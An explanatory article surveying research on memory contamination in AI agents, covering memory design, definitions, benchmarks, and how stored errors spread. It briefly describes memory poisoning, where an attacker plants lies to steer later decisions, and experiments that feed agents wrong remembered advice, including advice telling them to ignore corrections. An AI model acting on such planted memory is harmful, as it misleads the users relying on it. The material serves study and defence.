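# Memory contamination in AI agents, and write isolation as a defence

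## Long-term memory in AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, so that it can act over many steps instead of giving a single reply. Many agents also keep notes in a long-term store outside the model, which they search in later sessions. The notes let an agent resume a project after a week, or take account of a diet that the user mentioned a month ago. A mistake saved in the notes can also persist after the conversation ends. Researchers use the term "memory contamination" for false, unsupported or misfiled notes in such a store. One proposed defence is write isolation, which keeps new material out of long-term memory until it meets a set condition.

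### Why a model forgets

A language model produces text from two things: its weights, which training fixes, and its context window, which is the text in front of it at the moment. Ordinary use leaves the weights unchanged. When a session ends and its text leaves the window, nothing of it remains in the model. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes the interface as stateless: the developer's program sends the whole conversation again with every request. (An optional feature, still in beta, keeps the conversation on the server, but a thread expires five minutes after its last request.)

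A longer context window only delays the problem. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) lists models with windows from 128,000 to at least 10 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and gives two reasons why even these would fall short. A history of weeks or months eventually outgrows any window, and a remark about diet may be buried under hours of conversation about programming.

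An external memory can also save time, at some loss of accuracy. "Mem0: Building Production-Ready AI Agents with Scalable Long-Term Memory" tests its memory system on LoCoMo, a set of ten long conversations with about 200 questions on each. A model that read each whole conversation, about 26,000 tokens, scored 72.9% as judged by a second model, while the memory system scored 66.9%. However, 95% of answers took up to 17.1 seconds with the whole conversation and up to 1.4 seconds with the memory system. These figures come from GPT-4o-mini, a small model that is now old, and the trade-off may well differ for current models.

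Developers can also write new knowledge into the model's weights, but Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say in *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* that this takes a lot of compute and is liable to distort what the model has already learned. An external store lets an agent insert, edit and delete items without retraining the model.

Retrieval from an outside collection is older than agent memory. In retrieval-augmented generation, a model answers using passages from a collection such as Wikipedia. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes memory from this kind of retrieval by the extra decisions memory requires: what to store, when to revise it, how to resolve conflicts and what to delete. In many agents the model makes those decisions, so it can later retrieve its own errors.

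### One cycle: write, store, retrieve

Suppose a recruiter tells an agent that Alice, a job candidate, graduated in 2012, and the agent records 2015. Weeks later, the recruiter asks how many years of experience Alice has. The example of the wrong date comes from *ConsistencyGate* (Zhang and Li, 2026), a paper on checking facts before an agent stores them.

The cycle begins with extraction. Zhang and Li write c_t for what the agent observes at step t, such as a turn of conversation, a piece of a document or the output of a tool. A memory writer W, usually the language model with a special instruction, turns this into a set of candidate facts, F_t = W(c_t). In Mem0, built by Chhikara and colleagues, the model receives the newest pair of messages, the ten messages before them and a running summary of the conversation, and returns the points worth keeping. Here it should return "Alice graduated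 in 2012", but it returns "Alice graduated in 2015". Language models sometimes get such details wrong even when the source text is in the prompt.

The agent then stores the sentence as a record. In Zhang and Li's notation, the store is a list of pairs (m_i, t_i), where m_i is a text and t_i is its time. An agent may use a gate to reject some candidates, but the simplest agents store everything. Most systems also compute an embedding of the text, a long list of numbers, such that texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together.

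Retrieval happens when the recruiter's question arrives. The agent computes the embedding q of the question and compares it with the embedding m of each record, commonly by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(q, m) = (q · m) / (|q| |m|)

The agent copies the few records with the highest relevance scores into the prompt. The false record "Alice graduated in 2015" scores well because it concerns Alice and her education. It would score about the same with the right year, because the score doesn't measure whether a record is true. Zhang and Li point out that even a perfect search would return the false record, since it is the relevant one.

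In 2026, the model uses the information it has, counts from graduation, and answers eleven years, but the right answer is fourteen. The subtraction is correct, and nothing in the prompt shows that there is a problem.

### Kinds of record

Designers of agent memory borrow their terms from psychology, which distinguishes memory of events (episodic), general facts (semantic) and how to do things (procedural). *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) treats preferences as another kind, on the grounds that an agent weighs a fact as evidence but applies a preference as a standing instruction.

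| Kind | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Event | What happened, when, and with what result | On 4 March the recruiter went through Alice's application |
| General fact | A statement meant to hold beyond one occasion | Alice graduated in 2012 |
| Preference | How a user wants the agent to act | The recruiter wants shortlists of at most five names |
| Procedure or lesson | How to do a task, often drawn from earlier successes or failures | To estimate experience, subtract the year of graduation from the current year |

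An agent derives facts and preferences from its records of events, and procedures from its records of events that went well, so a mistake in an early record can pass into later records based on it. Ding and colleagues recount that older, hand-built cognitive architectures such as Soar kept these kinds of record separate by design. In an agent built on a language model, they are often the same sort of text, distinguished only by a tag.

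The kinds of memory also differ in how much an error affects. The wrong date affects estimates about Alice, but a wrong procedure, such as counting experience from the year a candidate *began* a degree, would distort the estimate for every candidate. Han and colleagues use the psychological terms only to compare designs, and the terms don't imply that the stores work as human memory does.

### Levels, and who moves material between them

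A hierarchical store has several levels, typically a short-lived working level that the model reads directly and one or more lasting levels that the agent must search. (Some researchers also use the term for a set of separate stores, one for each kind of record.) Such a store needs some way to decide what moves from the working level to a lasting one, and when. Three well-known systems made this decision in different ways.

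*MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders et al., 2023) borrows its design from computer operating systems, which move data between a small, fast memory and a large, slow disk. In MemGPT, the fast memory is the context window, which holds fixed instructions, a block of working notes and a queue of recent messages. A database of all past messages and an archive for texts of any length sit outside the context window.

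The model chooses what to save and calls functions to write it to the notes or the archive. When the context window is, for example, 70% full, the surrounding software prompts the model to save by warning that it will soon remove messages. At 100%, the software removes a batch of messages and has the model write a new summary from the old summary and the removed messages. The removed messages stay in the database.

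In a test about earlier sessions, GPT-4 answered 92.5% of questions correctly with MemGPT and 32.1% with only a summary of those sessions. MemGPT has since become the Letta platform, according to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026). An agent with this design can move an important fact to the archive and then have no sign that the fact exists, a characteristic weakness that *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) calls "memory blindness".

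Fixed rules do most of this work in MemoryOS, which Kang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Memory OS of AI Agent*, describe. Its short-term level is a queue of seven exchanges, each a question with its reply. When the queue is full, the oldest exchange moves to a middle level, where the software groups exchanges by topic. Each topic has a "heat", which with the published settings is

heat = number of retrievals + number of exchanges + recency,

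where recency falls from 1 towards 0 as time passes since the last retrieval. Once heat exceeds 5, a language model extracts facts and traits from the topic and writes them to the lasting level. A topic with four exchanges and one very recent retrieval has a heat of almost 6 and passes. The formula has no term for accuracy. It settles when extraction takes place, and the extraction may still turn 2012 into 2015.

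After every pair of messages, Mem0 uses a model to extract candidate facts and immediately determine what to do with each. Because it doesn't wait for the context window to fill or a topic to become active enough, an error can enter long-term memory within a single exchange.

Since then, designers have handed more of these decisions to models and have begun to train models to make them. The model in *MemReader* (2026) learns when to write a fact, search the store, hold material in a buffer or discard it. Commercial products give models similar freedom. With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, Claude creates, reads, updates and deletes files that persist between sessions.

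### Appending, updating and consolidating

A write can leave the earlier contents of the store alone, replace part of them or merge them, and which it does matters a good deal for errors. In a variant of the earlier example, the agent gets the date right in its first conversation about Alice, so the store holds "Alice graduated in 2012". It mistakenly changes the date to 2015 in a second conversation.

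If the agent appends, it adds the new record and keeps the old one. The store now contains a contradiction, but a search about Alice's education will probably return both dates, so the agent can detect the conflict and ask about it.

Updating removes that chance. *Uni-Mem* (2026), which trains a model to manage memory, specifies that an update replaces a record's text and embedding and keeps only its identifier, so the wording about 2012 is lost. The update operation is meant only for an explicit correction or replacement of the same stored fact, and a separate operation creates records for new facts.

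Mem0 leaves a similar choice to the model. The model compares the candidate fact with the ten most similar records and picks one of four operations: add a record, update one, delete one that the new information contradicts, or do nothing. A deletion prompted by the false date would remove the true date. A variant of Mem0 that stores facts as a graph marks outdated relationships as invalid instead of deleting them.

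Consolidation merges or summarises several records and stores the result in a lasting level of memory. From the false date and some notes on job openings, an agent might produce "Alice, a 2015 graduate with eleven years of experience, suits mid-level roles". This text contains both the false date and a conclusion based on it, and the records that would have shown the date was wrong may no longer exist.

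Systems differ in how much they check at this point. *MEMOIR* (2026) appends each new interaction and tries to merge records only in a periodic "sleep" phase. A merged text replaces its originals if it passes two scoring thresholds and is short enough relative to their combined length. The merged text inherits the highest importance weight among the originals. When one record supersedes another, the system reversibly retires the older one.

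The instructions in *Use and Disuse* (2026) rely more on the first check, a test of whether an item is worth keeping. Knowledge the agent has already consolidated "is not judged again", though a later statement may revise it. A false date that seemed worth keeping would therefore stay until something contradicted it.

### How experiments score memory

In most experiments on agent memory, researchers ask the agent questions about past conversations and compare its answers with reference answers. Many report the F1 score, which ranges from 0 for no word overlap to 1 for full overlap. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer).

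Word overlap is a poor measure of small factual errors. If the reference is "Alice graduated in 2012" and the agent answers "Alice graduated in 2015", three of the four words in each sentence match, so F1 is 0.75. Chhikara and colleagues raise this objection using the example of a wrong birth month, and so report a judge model's verdict alongside F1. An improvement in F1 alone is therefore weak evidence that an agent has stopped getting dates wrong.

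### Why a bad write differs from a bad answer

If an agent without long-term memory misread 2012 as 2015, it would give the recruiter one wrong answer. The recruiter might catch the mistake, but even if they didn't, it wouldn't carry over to later sessions.

A stored mistake can cause repeated errors because, in Zhang and Li's words, "a fact written once is read back many times". Suppose an agent wrongly records that Alice has eleven years of experience. The next month it might reject her for a post that requires twelve, and later it might base a suggested salary on the same wrong figure. These look like separate errors to anyone reading the answers, and correcting one does not prevent the next unless the agent also changes the record.

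Ding and colleagues observe that when an agent resets after each task, a designer can judge safety one task at a time by checking that the prompt is clean and that the agent has permission for its tool calls. Such checks on the current session do not help much when the agent has long-term memory, because a fault may already be stored there before the session starts.

A bad record has no effect if no later search returns it, and the model may discount it when reading it beside the original conversation. The damage depends on how many later tasks retrieve the record, how often the model relies on it and how serious each resulting mistake is. A designer can rarely know any of these when the record is written, which seems to favour care over what enters memory. Research has focused more on retrieval, however. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues classified, 269 dealt with retrieving records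 and 87 with validating them.

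## What memory contamination is and where it enters

Researchers trying to keep bad records out of an agent's memory don't yet agree on what makes a record bad. Three papers from 2026 use "memory contamination" for three different faults: false records, records of different kinds that the agent mixes up, and old records that become harder to find or less distinct as new material is added. A memory store can have one of these faults without the others, so a claim that a system reduces contamination means little unless readers know which fault its designers meant.

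### Three definitions

Zhang and Li define contamination as something one can count. For a store M, the contamination rate is

ρ = (number of records m in M with Verify(m) = False) / (number of records in M),

where Verify(m) compares the record with its source context, the material from which the agent extracted it. "False" here means that the source does not support the record. A store of 200 records, ten of them unsupported, has a rate of 5%. In their experiments, Zhang and Li know the value of Verify in advance because they generated the false facts themselves. For a working agent, they suggest an audit or human review.

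The rate counts every record equally, whether the agent reads it daily or never. Adding 200 trivial but accurate records to the store above would halve the rate to 2.5% without removing any errors. The rate also does not cover anything the agent failed to write down, so Zhang and Li report recall as well, the share of correct candidate facts that the agent admits. Their experiments start from a rate of 50% because they supplied equal numbers of true and false facts, so this figure is not an estimate of how often agents make mistakes.

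A store can also mislead an agent when every record in it is true. *MEMGUARD* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes "heterogeneous memory contamination", a loss of reliability that occurs when an agent treats events, general facts and procedures as interchangeable evidence. In its example, a user with a headache asks whether to take ibuprofen. The store holds a general fact (ibuprofen can trigger symptoms in people with asthma), an event (the user's friend took ibuprofen for a headache and felt better) and a procedure (for headaches, recommend common over-the-counter painkillers). All three records match their sources, and the contamination rate is zero. But the event and the procedure resemble the question more closely than the asthma warning does, so the search ranks the warning below them and the model may recommend the drug.

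The same confusion can happen at the write. If the agent turns the friend's experience into "ibuprofen is effective for headaches", it has stored a general fact on the strength of one event. That record would probably fail Zhang and Li's test too, so the two definitions overlap. (MemGuard, the system that Ha and colleagues propose, gives each kind of record its own store.)

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use "memory contamination" in *GAM* to mean the damage that continuous updates do to an agent's existing memories. They name two forms. Memory loss occurs when an established record is so weakly linked to the rest of the store that the agent effectively forgets it. Semantic drift occurs when updates blend distinct topics, as when notes on two job candidates merge into one topic about hiring. Their system, GAM, keeps a conversation separate from long-term memory until its topic is complete.

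Neither form has a measure comparable to the contamination rate. Wu and colleagues include an "interference cost" in their formal statement of the problem, but say that an agent cannot compute it exactly during a conversation. In their experiments, they report the word overlap between the agent's answers and reference answers. Less interference should raise this score, but better search or fuller records could raise it too.

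### Hard cases

Suppose Alice falsely tells the recruiter's agent that she once managed a team of twenty, and the agent records this faithfully. By Zhang and Li's definition the record is clean, because the source supports it. They warn that users may take a store that has passed such a check as verified fact, although the check only compared it with "a potentially unreliable source context". The record would be both true and faithful to the source if it read "Alice said on 4 March that she had managed a team of twenty". The shorter "Alice has managed a team of twenty" is faithful to the source but false. It turns an event (Alice made a claim) into a general fact, which is close to the fault that Ha and colleagues describe.

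A record can also become false after the agent has stored it correctly. For example, a user may say they live in Berlin and later move to Amsterdam. If Verify compares the record with the conversation it came from, it will always find "the user lives in Berlin" supported. Ha and colleagues use this example in their classification of errors, and call the record an update error if the user mentioned the move in a later conversation. If the user never mentioned it, the agent has done nothing wrong and there is no fault under any of the three definitions, but the agent will still give the wrong city. A date on the record would at least let the model treat it with caution.

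Jokes are harder to classify. A recruiter says, "I'd hire anyone who brings cake", and the agent records a preference for candidates who bake. The record fits the recruiter's words but not what the recruiter meant, so the contamination rate depends on whether the person or model behind Verify recognises irony. The closest label in Ha and colleagues' classification is "spurious inference", a conclusion that the agent stores as fact on weak evidence. Their example is a remark about stress at work that the agent records as an anxiety disorder.

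The definitions differ most on a correct record that no search ever returns. Such a record doesn't affect the contamination rate, because it is true. Wu and colleagues would call it memory loss if updates had made the record unreachable. Ha and colleagues list a "retrieval miss" among contamination errors, although their own definition should cover a miss only when poor separation between kinds of record caused it. It seems more useful to call this a retrieval fault, because the record itself is already correct. "Contamination" can then mean only that a store contains something false, unsupported or misfiled.

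### Poisoning and passing errors

None of these definitions requires an attacker. The false date in Alice's record came from a model that misread its source. Memory poisoning is contamination that someone causes on purpose, and the resulting record may look exactly like an accidental error. A lie that an attacker tells the agent to influence a later decision even passes the test of support, so a contamination rate of zero does not rule out poisoning.

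Contamination also differs from a passing error because it persists after the session ends. *MemTrace* (Deng, Zhong et al., 2026) describes a preference that the agent stores correctly but later overwrites with a wrong update, which causes a failure long afterwards. A practical test for contamination is whether the agent can still retrieve the error in a new session with an empty context window. A passing error becomes contamination when the agent saves its mistaken answer.

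### Testing each operation separately

An agent's answers alone do not show which memory operation went wrong, so *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark that also checks the memory records. Wu and colleagues cite the paper for the term "memory contamination", though it mostly uses "memory hallucination" for fabricated, wrong, conflicting or missing memories.

The dataset contains conversations for 20 invented users. Changes in the users' careers, health and tastes were scripted first and the conversations generated from the scripts, so the facts each conversation should add or change were known in advance. There are 14,948 such facts and 3,467 questions. Human reviewers checked 700 sessions, more than half of the total, and judged 95.7% of the material correct.

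The benchmark feeds the conversations to a memory system one session at a time and runs three tests along the way.

- **Extraction.** Recall is the share of scripted facts that the system captured. Accuracy is the average score of the records it stored: full credit if the conversation or the reference list supports everything in the record, half if they support part of it, and none otherwise. The judge, GPT-4o, may not use outside knowledge, so a faithfully recorded lie would count as accurate here too.
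- **Updating.** For each scripted change, the judge decides whether the system updated its memory correctly, wrongly or not at all.
- **Question answering.** The system retrieves records for each question, GPT-4o answers from them, and the judge marks the answer as correct, fabricated or incomplete.

On the shorter of two versions, with about 160,000 tokens of conversation per user, the results were as follows. (Zep offers no way to list the records from one session, so it has no extraction scores.)

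| System | Recall of facts | Accuracy of records | Correct updates | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74.1% | 59.6% | 62.1% | 67.2% |
| Zep | – | – | 47.3% | 55.5% |
| Mem0, graph version | 43.3% | 61.9% | 24.5% | 54.7% |
| Supermemory | 41.5% | 60.8% | 16.4% | 54.1% |
| Mem0 | 42.9% | 60.9% | 25.5% | 53.0% |
| Memobase | 14.6% | 32.3% | 5.2% | 35.3% |

These figures roughly show how contaminated a store becomes when nobody plants errors in it. Since a partly supported record earns half credit, an accuracy of 60.9% means that between 39% and 78% of Mem0's records contained something unsupported. Most of the unsupported content was in records that went beyond the reference list. Of Mem0's 16,291 records, the 10,556 that covered only matters on the list scored 86%, so the other 5,735 must have averaged about 14%. The judge may have been too strict about details missing from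 the list, but the gap is large, and the MemOS figures show the same pattern.

Chen and colleagues also planted 2,648 distractors, false details that the assistant mentions and the user never confirms. In one, the assistant recalls support from the user's friends "Linda and Mark", and the user replies with thanks to Linda and Joseph. Memobase ignored 81% of the distractors but also missed most of the genuine facts. MemOS captured the most genuine facts and ignored 45% of the distractors. Distractors reveal a gap in the definition of a false record, because if the source context includes the assistant's own words, an assistant's mistake can support a record of that mistake.

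Chen and colleagues conclude that errors build up during extraction and updating and then carry over into answers. Their evidence is that systems with better extraction and updating also answer better, but how much the systems miss seems to matter most. MemOS and Mem0 have almost equally accurate records, yet MemOS captures far more facts and its share of correct answers is 14 points higher. On the longer version of the test, which pads each user's history with irrelevant conversation to about a million tokens, the accuracy of MemOS's records fell from 59.6% to 43.8%, while its share of correct answers fell only from 67.2% to 64.4%. Stored records can evidently become much less accurate with little effect on the test score, so the score is a poor measure of contamination.

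The three tests are not fully independent. A system cannot update a fact that it never extracted, and Chen and colleagues blame this for most of the missing updates. Less than 2% of updates were wrong rather than missing, but few facts reached the stage where a system could update them wrongly. The judge also receives only the ten records that a search returns for each change, so a correct update that the search overlooks would count as missing. Chen and colleagues do not score retrieval on its own, because a search rarely generates new text and so rarely invents anything.

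### Tracing wrong answers back to a stage

Ha and colleagues worked backwards from 300 wrong answers, drawn at random from the output of existing memory systems on LoCoMo. They had GPT-5.2 compare each answer with the retrieved records, the full memory store and the original conversation. The sample covered both questions that the conversation answered and questions that it didn't, which the system should have declined to answer.

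For a question that had an answer, the judge went through these steps:

1. Do the retrieved records contain the right answer? If they do, the judge decides whether the other retrieved records misled the model (a retrieval error) or the model reasoned badly from good evidence (a composition error).
2. If they do not, is the right answer anywhere in the store? If it is, the search missed it, which is a retrieval error.
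3. If it is not in the store, is it in the conversation? If it is, the agent failed to record it, distorted it or failed to update it, which is a writing error.

This procedure assigned 63.8% of the wrong answers to retrieval.

For unanswerable questions, the judge looked for the source of the invented reply. It checked the store first, then the retrieved records, and attributed the error to the model's generation only if neither could explain the reply. It attributed 97.7% of these errors to writing to the store. In a separate analysis, Ha and colleagues found that 55.6% of the errors on answerable questions and 66.6% of those on unanswerable ones involved a mix-up between kinds of record.

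The 97.7% figure probably overstates the role of writing. The judge first checks the store for a record behind the reply and stops if it finds one. Retrieved records come from the store, so the judge will usually stop there even when the model drew its reply from a retrieved record. The instructions also let the judge count a record that is "only loosely related" to the reply. Suppose the store correctly says that a user had a health check-up, and the model invents a blood type. Ha and colleagues give this as an example of a retrieval error, but a judge who follows their steps could trace the reply to the check-up record and blame the write. Human reviewers agreed with 93% of the detailed labels, which supports the judge's reading of each case but doesn't test the order of the checks.

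### What a better write cannot fix

Admission gates and buffers act when the agent writes, so they can't fix a plain retrieval miss, where the right record is already in the store. If the labels are right, these misses account for 63.8% of the wrong answers to answerable questions, and perfect writing would correct at most the other 36.2%. In practice it would correct fewer, because some of the remainder are composition errors. An agent that gets 70 out of 100 answerable questions right would reach 81 at best. A strict gate could even lower the score, since the agent can't retrieve true facts that the gate rejected.

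The limit is approximate, because some errors classified as retrieval errors begin with a bad write. For example, the store may hold both 2012, the correct year, and 2015 as Alice's year of graduation. If the search returns both and the model answers 2015, the judge finds the right answer among the retrieved records and classifies the error as a retrieval error. Keeping 2015 out of the store would have prevented it.

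A more direct method is to repair one stage and see whether the answer changes. Deng and colleagues call a faulty operation decisive if replacing its output with the correct one would turn the failure into a success, assuming every later step works ideally. They define the cause of the failure as the earliest decisive operation. They use this definition as a standard for human annotators because rerunning every later step would take too many resources.

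Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) did make such replacements in *MemDoctor*, using a small 4-billion-parameter model and conversations that include images. They traced 394 of 467 failures to a stage: 34% to retrieval, 18% to writing, 10% to updating and 38% to answering. Writing and updating together account for 28%, which fits the limit from LoCoMo reasonably well given how different the two set-ups are.

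Diagnosis by a model alone is less dependable. GPT-5.4, using Deng and colleagues' tracing method, named the right type of error in 54% of 160 failures that people had labelled. Jiang and colleagues planted wrong values in a memory store and asked the model that built the memory to find the cause of its wrong answers. Even when told that its answer was wrong, the model mostly attributed the error to the answering stage, because the false record seemed to support the answer. A diagnosis that relies on the stored evidence will therefore tend to undercount bad writes. The judge in Ha and colleagues' study had the correct answers and the original conversations, which should have protected it from this mistake.

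The share of failures that each stage causes also depends on what the agent has to remember. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) examined 722 cases in which Mem0 passed a test of knowing a user's preference but failed to act on it. Retrieval caused nearly half of the failures when the user had stated the preference explicitly. Across all conditions, the most common cause was that the model received the right passage but failed to understand the preference.

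*Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (Yuan, Su and Yao, 2026) compared the effects of writing and search by testing all nine combinations of three ways of writing (raw pieces of conversation, extracted facts and summaries) and three search methods on 1,540 LoCoMo questions. Average accuracy ranged from 57.1% with keyword search to 77.2% with a hybrid search that a model re-ranks. The averages for the three ways of writing differed by only about 6 points, although the gap reached 13 points under keyword search. Raw conversation, which has no extraction step that could turn 2012 into 2015, did best with two of the three search methods.

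This supports the view that how an agent searches its memory matters more than the form in which it stores records. It is weaker evidence against checking records as they are written, because none of the three writing methods tests whether a record is true. Yuan and colleagues also count a fact missing from the store as a retrieval failure. They leave out LoCoMo's unanswerable questions, where an invented record can supply an answer that the conversation never contained.

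## How a stored error spreads into later decisions

A false record can mislead an agent during a later task. The agent may then save what it did, adding a second error to the store. Experiments have measured fairly directly how false records mislead agents. The evidence that this leads to new stored errors comes mainly from two mathematical models and their accompanying experiments, which differ on what eventually happens to a contaminated store.

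### Agents imitate what they retrieve

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin et al., 2025) studies agents that store records of their past tasks. Each record pairs a task with what the agent did, and the agent retrieves the records most similar to a new task to use as examples. One agent writes code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, one plans the path of a self-driving car, and one identifies attacks on a network of connected devices. Most of the tests used GPT-4o-mini.

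Xiong and colleagues found that the more a new task resembled one retrieved from memory, the more the agent's output resembled the retrieved output. They call this "experience-following", and they also found it with the larger models GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. The correlation alone doesn't prove that the agents copy, because similar tasks usually call for similar answers.

A second comparison, on the driving agent, tests the cause more directly. The agent retrieved the same examples as before, but the researchers replaced the stored paths with correct ones. It immediately did better, so the errors in its examples had been hurting its performance. When the agent stored all its work, the gap between the ordinary and error-free versions widened as the run went on, as one would expect if errors pass from old records into new ones.

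Xiong and colleagues also varied what the agents stored. The table gives the share of tasks that each agent got right.

| What the agent stored | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting records only | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| All its work | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Work that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Work that matched the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

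Two of the agents did worse when they stored everything than when they stored nothing new, although their memories had grown more than tenfold. The last row is closer to an upper limit than a practical option, because the researchers used the benchmark's answers in place of a strict human reviewer. Approval by a language model is easier to arrange, but while it nearly doubled the health agent's score, the driving agent scored lower with it than with its starting records alone.

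Deleting records gave similarly mixed results. A rule that removed rarely retrieved records shrank the stores by 60% to 85% and lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 points. Another rule removed records that had led to poor results when the agent used them as examples. Some of these records came from tasks that looked like the new one but needed a different solution. When results were judged against the correct answers, this rule raised the network agent's accuracy from 63.3% to 67.7%. When a language model judged the results, the same agent's accuracy fell from 60.7% to 53.1%. Unreliable judgments let bad records into the store and can also cause good ones to be deleted.

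### Following a wrong memory through a long task

An agent that starts a task on bad advice has chances to notice if the task takes many steps. In *The Compliance Trap*, Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026) examined how often agents do notice. They gave web-browsing agents a short passage of remembered advice that was helpful, plausible but wrong for the task, or about a different task on the same site. They also ran each case from the same starting point without any memory. They prepared the main passages themselves, so the experiment shows how agents treat bad advice, not how often they would store it.

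The first tests used 77 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites. With the wrong advice in view at every step, the five models followed it at the first step in 63% to 72% of tasks. The researchers then measured the harm on just those tasks:

damage per compliance = average of (success without memory − success with wrong advice),

where success is 1 or 0 for each task.

| Model | Followed the advice | Success without memory | Success with wrong advice |
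|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 63% | 23.4% | 21.3% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 69% | 26.4% | 17.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 63% | 38.1% | 30.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72% | 46.3% | 27.8% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 66% | 49.0% | 23.5% |

Chen, Bai and Yuille conclude that models comply about equally often and that their success rates then fall to a similarly low level, so the stronger models lose more. This is partly arithmetic, since a model that succeeds 23% of the time can't lose 25 percentage points. But the stronger models mostly also lost a larger share of their successes. Qwen3.5 27B lost about half, while the smallest Gemma model lost about a tenth. Model family also seems to matter, because Gemma 4 26B lost a smaller share than the weaker Qwen3.5 9B.

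These results are less certain than they appear in the table. Only the two largest losses were statistically distinguishable from zero, and the 77 tasks were ones where memory had already changed the outcome for a Qwen model, which probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers therefore built MemTrapBench, a set of 231 browser tasks, each with a tempting wrong option. On these tasks, wrong advice lowered success by 9.5 to 26.0 points in the four models reported. Advice about a different task changed success by less than 3 points, so the longer prompt did not cause the drop.

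Agents given wrong advice rarely got back on course. In the two Qwen models on WebArena, agents that had departed from their memory-free run under wrong advice returned to it by step 14 in 7% to 15% of cases, compared with 27% to 42% under helpful advice. In some MemTrapBench tasks, the page showed an explicit correction, but the agent's memory contained an instruction to ignore such corrections. Success on these tasks fell by 4 to 25 points.

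The harm may also depend on task length, although the evidence is thin. On a benchmark with a median of three steps, wrong advice did no consistent damage. At seven steps it lowered Qwen3.5 27B's score by 20.8 points, and at fifteen steps by 21.2. Chen, Bai and Yuille say the damage grows with length, but the results for the two Qwen models fit better with damage that appears between three and seven steps and then levels off. The three benchmarks differ in more than length, and all involve web browsing, so the result may not apply to agents that write code.

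A warning in the prompt to verify the memory before acting reduced the damage to Qwen3.5 27B by 17.2 points, but it also reduced the gain from helpful memories by 11.0 points. The warning seems to have made the model less likely to use any memory, without making it much better at telling good advice from bad.

### How one error produces another

In the browsing experiments, the wrong advice is in one passage that someone could remove. Removal is harder once an agent has saved work influenced by an error. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call the resulting cycle "error reproduction". An agent retrieves a faulty rule, follows it, and stores a record of what it did. Later it draws lessons from that record and arrives at the same faulty rule again. Deleting the original rule leaves behind the record of the mistaken actions and any rules the agent has already derived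 from it.

Suppose the recruiter's agent rejects Alice because of the wrong graduation date and records the rejection. A later summary of her applications might describe her as too junior for senior posts. Correcting the date to 2012 would not change that summary.

Wang and colleagues compared stores that hold records of past work, rules inferred from such records, or both. Adding rules to the records lowered success in seven of the nine combinations of three benchmarks and three models. In their own design, the agent keeps only the records, writes fresh guidance for a task when needed, and discards the guidance afterwards. This design did better than the three other stores in eight of the nine combinations.

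Error reproduction would explain these results, but so would simpler problems. A stored rule may omit a condition that mattered, or take up prompt space that a more useful record would have filled. The researchers' direct evidence is an association between earlier rules and later ones. They also point out that their design leaves one way for errors to spread, because temporary guidance can still affect the work that the agent records.

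Errors can also persist within a single task if the model rewrites its notes at every step. *KEEPER* (2026) describes how a wrong claim passes from one version of the notes to the next and misleads the agent. Rewriting can also erase evidence of a mistake. In an experiment in *AMBER* (2026), web agents that overwrote their notes lost the website's error message within three steps in more than 90% of runs. They repeated each rejected action 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.29 times for agents that only added to their notes.

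### An agent that grades its own work

Agents that learn from past attempts need to know which attempts succeeded. A benchmark supplies the answers, but in ordinary use the agent, or a similar model, usually has to grade the work. Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, model what happens when the agent trusts the records that pass its own grading. The model uses five quantities:

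- p is the share of trusted records that are wrong.
- e0 is the base error rate, the share of tasks that the agent gets wrong when no trusted record is wrong.
- k is the coupling, the amount by which the error rate would rise if the trusted records went from all right to all wrong.
- l is the chance that a wrong attempt passes the grading.
- s is the chance that a right attempt passes.

The agent's error rate is then e = e0 + k p, up to a maximum of 1. A fraction e of its attempts are wrong, and a fraction l of those pass, so wrong attempts that pass make up e l of all attempts. Right attempts that pass make up (1 − e) s. The store settles when the wrong share among newly trusted records equals the wrong share already there:

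p = e l / (e l + (1 − e) s)

The denominator equals e (l − s) + s. Multiplying both sides by it and replacing e with e0 + k p gives

p [(e0 + k p)(l − s) + s] = (e0 + k p) l.

Collecting the powers of p gives a quadratic equation:

k (l − s) p² + [e0 (l − s) + s − k l] p − e0 l = 0

As an illustration, take e0 = 0.3, l = 0.4 and s = 0.9. If memory had no effect on behaviour (k = 0), the wrong share would be 0.12 / 0.75 = 0.16. With k = 0.38 the equation becomes

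−0.19 p² + 0.598 p − 0.12 = 0,

and its only solution between 0 and 1 is about 0.215. Feedback has raised the wrong share by about a third, and the agent's error rate has gone from 30% to 38%.

Starting from a clean store, the agent makes errors on 30% of tasks, and 16% of the records it trusts are wrong. Those records raise its error rate to 36%, which raises the share of wrong records to 20%. That share rises to about 21.1% and then 21.4% in the next two rounds. Each increase is smaller than the last, so the store approaches a limit and does not fill up with errors. If the agent trusted all its work without grading it (l = s = 1), the limit would be e0 / (1 − k), or about 48%, so even lenient grading helps in this example.

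With a stronger coupling of k = 0.75 and the other values as before, the equation has two solutions, 0.4 and 0.8. A store that starts less than 80% wrong settles at 40% wrong, but one that starts above 80% becomes entirely wrong. Above a coupling of about 0.79, there is no such settling point, so every store becomes entirely wrong. Asadolahi and colleagues describe this threshold in general terms, and their measurements suggest that the agent they tested stays well below it.

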